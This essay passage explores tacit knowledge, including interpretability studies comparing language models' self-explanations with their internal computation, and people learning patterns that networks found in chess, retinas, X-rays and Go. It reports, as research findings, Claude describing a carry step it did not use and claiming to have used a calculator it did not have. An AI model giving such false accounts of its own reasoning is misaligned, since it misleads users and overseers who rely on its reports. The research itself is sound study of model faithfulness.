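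Critics also doubted that the knowledge was unconscious. In 1984, Don Dulany and colleagues asked people to mark the letters that made each string right or wrong. The marks, treated as rough rules, could account for how well people had sorted the strings. Reber and his colleagues replied that people might have sorted by feel and then marked something plausible, as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected.

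In 1989, Robert Mathews and colleagues used a better test, in which people stopped now and then to give instructions to a partner who had never studied the strings. The partners did better than chance but not as well as their instructors, so people could put part of what they knew into words. Some of the rest may have seemed impossible to state only because experimenters asked for the grammar, when people had learned something cruder.

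### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. They compared this process with the model's own explanation of it.

The researchers first trained a more readable network to stand in for the model's neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features, 30 million in this case, and uses only a few at a time. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added a correction wherever the substitute's activity differed from the model's. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and removed the weak connections, which left a diagram of the steps leading to the answer. Because the diagram describes the substitute, they tested it on the original model by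 suppressing or swapping features and checking whether the output changed as expected from the diagram.

The diagram for 36 + 59 has two main paths:

```
size         about 36 + about 60      →  the sum is near 92
last digit   ends in 6 + ends in 9    →  the sum ends in 5
together                              →  95
```

The estimate can be quite rough. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify it, and 92 is 3 away. The method resembles the range and last-digit heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B.

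The feature for adding 6 and 9 also became active in text that contained no sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that they had labelled the feature correctly, since nobody had designed the citation as a test of addition.

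When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, so it had not switched methods. The explanation is partly right, because the model does look up 6 + 9 much as a person would. But it leaves out the estimate and includes carrying the 1, a step that does not appear in the diagram.

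Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason for the difference. Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to develop its own internal method for doing them, so its explanations could differ from its method. Claude's answer is also what a stranger would say if asked how someone had added 36 and 59. Nisbett and Wilson found the same with people's explanations.

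The researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the diagrams they published come from those successes. Even these diagrams cover only a small part of what the model does. The part they missed could include something like a carry, though the two paths they found already produce the answer.

Ericsson and Simon advised having people think aloud, and models can do the equivalent by writing out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning is sometimes accurate. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its working for the square root of 0.64, a trace of its internal computation showed that it did use the square root of 64, as it had written. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace suggested that it had guessed. Recent models increasingly solve problems without visible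 reasoning, so there may be no written steps to check.

### Habits that nobody described

Models can also describe their own behaviour accurately. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models further on examples of a habit, such as always taking the riskier of two economic options. The examples never described the habit. When asked later, the models trained on risky choices described themselves as inclined to take risks. A model trained to write insecure code likewise described its code as insecure.

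The models could not have copied these descriptions from the new examples. But knowing what you tend to do is different from knowing how you do it. Someone may know that he always orders fish without knowing why he prefers it.

The models may have described themselves correctly without examining themselves. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, cite later work that captured the effect with a single pattern of activity specific to the habit. If training adds a pattern for "risky", that pattern could push both the model's choices and its description of itself towards risk. The choices and the description would then have what Davies calls a common cause.

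Felix Binder and colleagues ran a version of the stranger test, which Lederman and Mahowald also describe. They trained a second model on a first model's answers and asked both to predict what the first would do. The first model predicted better than the second, which suggests that it had some information an observer lacked. In other work, smaller models showed no such advantage when asked about their own knowledge of language.

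### Planted thoughts

A report about an inner state is hard to check unless someone already knows what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, who led the study of addition, created the state himself. He recorded a model's activity on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for bread. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed a thought and what the thought was about.

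To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. If it had mentioned the concept first, it might have inferred the injection from the word "bread" in its own answer. Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It never claimed to notice an injection in 100 trials without one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The injected patterns also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

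The ability was fragile. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, it appeared to notice the injection in just 2 of 50 trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detect injections most reliably when they answer as the assistant character that later training gives them. They conclude that this later training, rather than the initial training on text, largely brings out the ability.

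Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two large models that anyone can download, using 821 concepts:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the concept correctly, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they named common, concrete and pleasant things, above all apples. If they had a faint sense of the concept, their wrong guesses should have been near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and then make up the content. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

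Even the detection of injected patterns is partly in doubt. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported its own injections more often than that at the same setting, so it does seem to detect something, but an injected pattern can apparently also make a model agree to strange claims.

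Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. He made Claude answer with an unrelated word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it replied that the word was an accident. But if he injected the pattern for bread into its activity from before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. The model was evidently using its earlier activity to decide whether it had intended the word. The reason it gave was still made up, because Lindsey had put the word there.

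### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues asked which parts of its own activity a model can report. Their J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to translate neurons into words, finds a pattern of activity for each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. Averaged over a thousand varied texts, this pattern tends to make the model produce that word, now or later. The J-space is the part of the activity that a small number of these patterns can account for. About 25 patterns are usually active at once, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

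In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for soccer was active just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the J-lens is designed to find patterns that make the model say particular words. For a fairer comparison, the researchers took concept patterns like Lindsey's, found without the J-lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical pattern's variance. When they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept reached the model's top five answers 59% of the time. Swapping the outside part at the same strength worked 5% of the time, and not at all if they also held the J-space fixed.

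Models may have had such difficulty naming planted thoughts partly because most of each injected pattern probably lay outside the part of their activity that they can report on.

A model can also use information that is not in its J-space. When a text has lines of a fixed width, Claude starts each new line at about the right place, so something in the network must track line length. The researchers gave Claude such a text with three different tasks, then repeated each task while replacing any number in the forties in its J-space with the matching number in the sixties.

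| Task | Normal result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Breaks the line at about the right place | The same |
| Say how long the line is | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |

No numbers appeared in the J-space while the model was continuing the text. They appeared only when answering the question required them. The results were similar for eleven passages. The model resembles Polanyi's cyclist, who keeps his balance without knowing how, except that it can bring up the length when someone asks. Asking can therefore change what a model has available to report, so a correct answer about the length doesn't show that the number was available while the model was breaking lines.

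In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model worked on a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish.

All of these reports are about contents, such as a sport, a number or a language. A model that can report a line's length may still be unable to say how the network measured it. Reporting contents comes closer to explaining the method when a problem has separate steps. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, so the model would be right to say that it calculated those numbers in that order. An estimate such as "near 92" is harder to check with the J-lens, which finds only things with a one-word name and could miss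 the estimate even if the model could report it.

Gurnee and colleagues think the J-lens gives an incomplete picture of what a model can report, and they can't make sense of some of its output. Most of the results come from Anthropic's models. The outside commentaries on the paper, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, include Neel Nanda's reproduction of some results on a model anyone can download.

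### Measuring what words leave out

If the partner in Mathews's method has only the instructions to go on, the difference between the two people's scores roughly measures what the instructions left out. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, did something similar with 2.8 million texts and the choices people had made among them, such as which stories readers voted for and which papers won prizes.

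For each of 42 tasks, they trained one model to predict people's choices using only scores on stated criteria. Some criteria were checks that a program could run, and others were descriptions for a language model to apply, such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" for a mathematical answer. They trained another model on the texts themselves as well. They scored each model by how often it would rank a preferred text above another one, so guessing scores 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is then:

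share = (score with criteria − 0.5) / (score with full text − 0.5)

For votes on short stories on Reddit, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full text 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria achieved 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%, of the full text's gain.

| What the models predicted | Share that stated criteria captured |
|---|---|
| Short stories on editors' best-of lists | All of it |
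| Votes for jokes | About 85% |
| Prizes for research papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of research papers | 61% |
| Citations of research papers | 58% |
| Votes for short stories | 57% |

Criteria such as misdirection worked well for humour, which Spangher and colleagues had expected to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. On generated stories, the criteria favoured escalation and payoff, whereas the model that read the full text favoured rhythm, subtext and voice.

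The missing share might only reflect criteria that nobody had thought of, or accidental clues in the texts, such as signs of when someone posted a story. For the story votes, the researchers estimate that finding every remaining criterion would raise the lower score only to 0.668, and removing every accidental clue would reduce the higher one to about 0.73. After both adjustments, the criteria would capture about 73% of the preference, leaving a smaller gap.

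They avoid calling the gap tacit knowledge. Nobody asked the voters to explain their judgements, language models proposed and applied many of the criteria, and a better reader might do more with the same words. The gap also tends to be wider when more people take part in a judgement, so some of it may come from pooling their judgements rather than from any one voter.

The measure shows how well an explanation can substitute for a judgement, but not whether it describes how anyone made that judgement. Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 would get a perfect score, because anyone who follows it will add 36 and 59 correctly.

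## Teaching people the patterns that machines have found

If a person can learn a machine's pattern and use it on new cases, then people are able to recognise that pattern. If the lesson was given in words, somebody has also managed to state the pattern. People taught only through examples may learn it without being able to say what they learned.

### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but the comb that marks a rooster appears only about a month after hatching. So professional sexers squeeze open the chick's vent and look at a bump the size of a pinhead. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Yet *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that in many cases sexers claim to have no idea how they decide. The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* repeats one sexer's remark that "there was nothing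 there but I knew it was a cockerel."

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. He circled where to look on a set of pictures. The researchers noticed that the bump inside the circles bulged in males and was flat or hollow in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. They turned this into an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. It tells the reader to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above them. A male's bump is round, "like a ball or watermelon", and a female's is flat or pointed.

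People who knew nothing about chicks judged the sex of 18 pictured chicks, half of them male, before and after reading the sheet. Sixteen others judged the same pictures twice without reading it, and five professionals judged them once.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

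After reading the sheet, the novices also made mistakes more like the professionals'. The correlation between how hard each group found the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82. All five professionals misjudged one female whose hollow bump looked rounded in the photograph, as anyone relying on the bulge would. The similarity in mistakes is better evidence than the scores alone that novices and professionals used the same feature.

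The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from articles meant to show rare and difficult types. They were also flat, whereas a sexer can press on a live chick to make the shape clearer. Biederman and Shiffrar calculate that if the 18 types had appeared as often as they do in real flocks, the novices would have been right 89.8% of the time and the professionals 84.1%.

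A novice with the rule would still have struggled to make a living. In the 1960s one hatchery paid its sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer who was 99% accurate earned $6.40 per 1,000 chicks, while one who was 89.8% accurate would have owed the hatchery about $27.

The professionals recalled needing 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and over three years to reach their best. The last few per cent therefore took most of the time, and they spent much of it learning rare types, some of which do not show the bulge. The main rule fits in a diagram on a sheet of paper, but none of the professionals remembered seeing one like it during training.

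### Male and female eyes

In the chick study, people already had the skill and needed someone to describe it, whereas a network trained on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, had a skill that no doctor had. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that the network could tell a person's sex from such a photograph, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. This means that, given one male and one female eye chosen at random, the network would rate the male eye as more likely to be male 97% of the time. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports an AUC of 0.93 for a network that clinicians built without writing code, and notes that clinicians knew of no distinct differences between male and female retinas.

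Heat maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer, highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But a heat map doesn't show which features of the vessels matter, so Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used the maps as a source of guesses to test.

They trained their own network on 3,306 photographs, then used a program to alter photographs until the network rated them as strongly male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. The researchers used these pictures to list 14 possible differences, such as "the optic disc is larger in males", and measured each one in 100 photographs that the network had never processed. They found nine of the differences in those photographs,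 and five of the nine when they measured them again in 400 more.

The second check was necessary because male eyes had on average 44 more branching points in their blood vessels than female eyes in the first set, but only 17 more in the second. The table gives the second set's differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much eyes normally vary. For the last column, I calculated how well someone shown one male and one female eye could tell which was which from each sign alone, assuming that the measurements follow bell curves.

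| Sign of a male eye | Difference | Right answers from this sign alone |
|---|---|---|
| More branching points | 0.30 | 58% |
| More vessel branches | 0.27 | 58% |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.24 | 57% |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.21 | 56% |
| More of the upper outer quarter covered by vessels | 0.19 | 55% |

The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. The lesson lasted about 15 minutes and consisted of an illustrated presentation followed by 50 practice pairs with the right answers. Everyone picked out the male eye in 100 pairs before and after the lesson. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% and the others' from 52.0% to 66.2%, so years of examining retinas gave no advantage.

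This shows that people can learn to see something that doctors had overlooked, but not that they learned it entirely from the written signs. Even if the five signs were unrelated, someone who combined them perfectly would be right only about 65% of the time. Three of them measure nearly the same thing, so the true limit is probably lower. People did slightly better than that. They may have learned something else from the practice pairs, or the test pairs may have been easier than average. A group that practised without the presentation would have helped to show how much people learned from the written signs.

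The people's test measures the same thing as an AUC, so we can roughly compare the two. Delavari and colleagues' own network scored 0.73 on photographs from the Vancouver hospital that supplied the test sets for the 14 guesses, and 0.66 on a public collection. They say this is consistent with people having learned everything they could from the network. But Poplin's network, trained on over 500 times as many photographs, scored 0.97. Guessing would score 0.5, so people did 0.16 better than chance and Poplin's network did 0.47 better. By that measure, the lesson conveyed about a third of what a network can find.

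Nobody has checked whether the network uses the five signs. One test would be to lighten the ring around the optic disc in a photograph and see whether the network's answer moves towards "female". The network built without code did much worse on eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, which suggests that it relied partly on that area, but none of the five signs concerns the fovea. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the best predictions as elusive.

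### AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for ideas that human players lacked, without deciding in advance what those ideas might be.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a weighted sum of neurons that was higher at every step of the preferred line. Here is an invented example with three neurons:

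| Position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, after one move | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Rejected line, after one move | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preferred line, after two moves | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Rejected line, after two moves | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Neuron 2 has a higher value in the preferred line at both steps, so a weight of 1 for neuron 2 and 0 for the others separates the two lines. One of the real layers has 16,384 neurons, and the procedure keeps the total size of the weights as small as possible, which leaves most of them at zero. Each list of weights is a candidate concept, and its examples are other positions in which the same weights separate the preferred line from a rejected one.

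Most candidate concepts were useless, because they applied to a single position or helped nobody play better. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of a concept's examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. They compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check whether any lesson from a stronger player would have helped as much. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

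The remaining concepts also had to be new to people. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activity on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, then checked which set of patterns could better reproduce each concept. They dropped the 27.1% of concepts that the patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently reproduce better than those from grandmasters' games. Of every thousand original candidates, about 17 would survive both stages. "New" here means rare in human games as AlphaZero represents them, so some players may already know these concepts.

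Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
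|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but given those counts, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain is still larger than chance would usually produce, though much less certain than reported.

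The grandmasters may also have learned, more generally, that these puzzles tend to have strange-looking answers. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already search for such moves. A comparison group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers made that comparison with the student network but not with people.

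In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn in front of the king, and then moved the bishop back to that square. The pawn move weakened the king's defences enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. This explanation of one position is easy to follow, but it is much harder to say what the position has in common with the concept's other examples. The researchers describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that this description may not capture the concept, and a beginner could hardly use it to find the bishop's move.

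Other work suggests why these concepts are hard to describe. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may still contain those ideas in a form that their method misses.

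### Race in X-rays

Networks can also predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, but so far nobody has found a sign of it to teach people. *Reading Race*, a 2021 preprint by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, reported these predictions, and the group published the work in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, on the same scale as the retinal networks, although medical experts could not tell race from the images.

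The researchers checked several explanations by asking how well each could predict race without the image:

| Possible explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Which diseases the patient had | 0.61 |
| Breast density, for mammograms | 0.61 |

They also removed the brightest parts of chest X-rays, in case the networks were relying on denser bone, and the networks still did well. Cropping and blurring the images didn't prevent the predictions either, nor did filtering out the coarse or the fine detail. The information isn't confined to one place or one level of detail, so it's hard to point to, unlike the bump on a chick. Several weak clues could still add up to a strong one, even if each has been ruled out on its own.

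Part of the answer may lie in how hospitals take and process the X-rays. In 2024 William Lotter showed, using two large collections of chest X-rays, that technical settings such as contrast and field of view influence the race that a network predicts. This partly reflected differences in how the original images of patients of different races had been made. Correcting for the settings also reduced a known bias that made networks miss disease more often in some groups of patients.

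If they explain much of it, then some of the patterns the networks found are in hospitals rather than in bodies. A radiologist could perhaps learn to notice the contrast of an image, but the lesson might fail at a hospital with different practices. A successful lesson would then show that people can learn the pattern, but they would still be wrong about what they had learned to recognise.

### Go moves without reasons

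Go players have been learning from machines for most of a decade, usually without any explanation. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train daily with programs such as KataGo and reproduce the moves it suggests. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the AI's choice more than 37% of the time. Even top players don't understand all of these moves, according to a feature by Michelle Kim in MIT Technology Review, quoted in towforce's *Article* (2026). One top player says the AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension".

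Players disagree about how much they have learned from AI. Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, said in September 2026 that Go had shown how quickly people improve as they study and understand AI (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). Shin, Kim and colleagues used an AI to judge more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, and found that decisions improved after programs surpassed people (2023, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*). TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive player who practises with AI, argues that the same data show only a minimal effect (2025, *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*).

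Better moves don't prove that players understand more. Professionals have improved most in the early part of the game, where a memorised sequence is most likely to help. A player who has memorised that sequence and one who knows why it works will make the same moves until an opponent does something unexpected. A reader's comment on *how go players disempower themselves to ai* describes chess players who memorise long computer lines and struggle as soon as the game departs from those lines. A fairer test would be to change a familiar position slightly, so that the memorised move becomes a mistake, and check whether players notice.

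People can learn without a stated rule by practising on examples, as well as by memorising moves. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists acquire much of their competence by practising on shared examples, which teach what rules cannot. The grandmasters learned from examples in much this way. Unlike a player who repeats a memorised opening, they had to apply what they had learned to positions they had not studied. Chick sexing takes both instruction and practice, because the instruction sheet explains what a male bump looks like, but the grip needed to expose it on a live chick has to be practised.

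A person who learns a pattern by practice may still be unable to put it into words. Researchers could test this with the method Robert Mathews applied to artificial grammars. A grandmaster who had learned one of AlphaZero's concepts would write instructions for another grandmaster who had never seen the examples. If the second player improved more on that concept's puzzles than on others, the instructions would have conveyed at least part of the concept.
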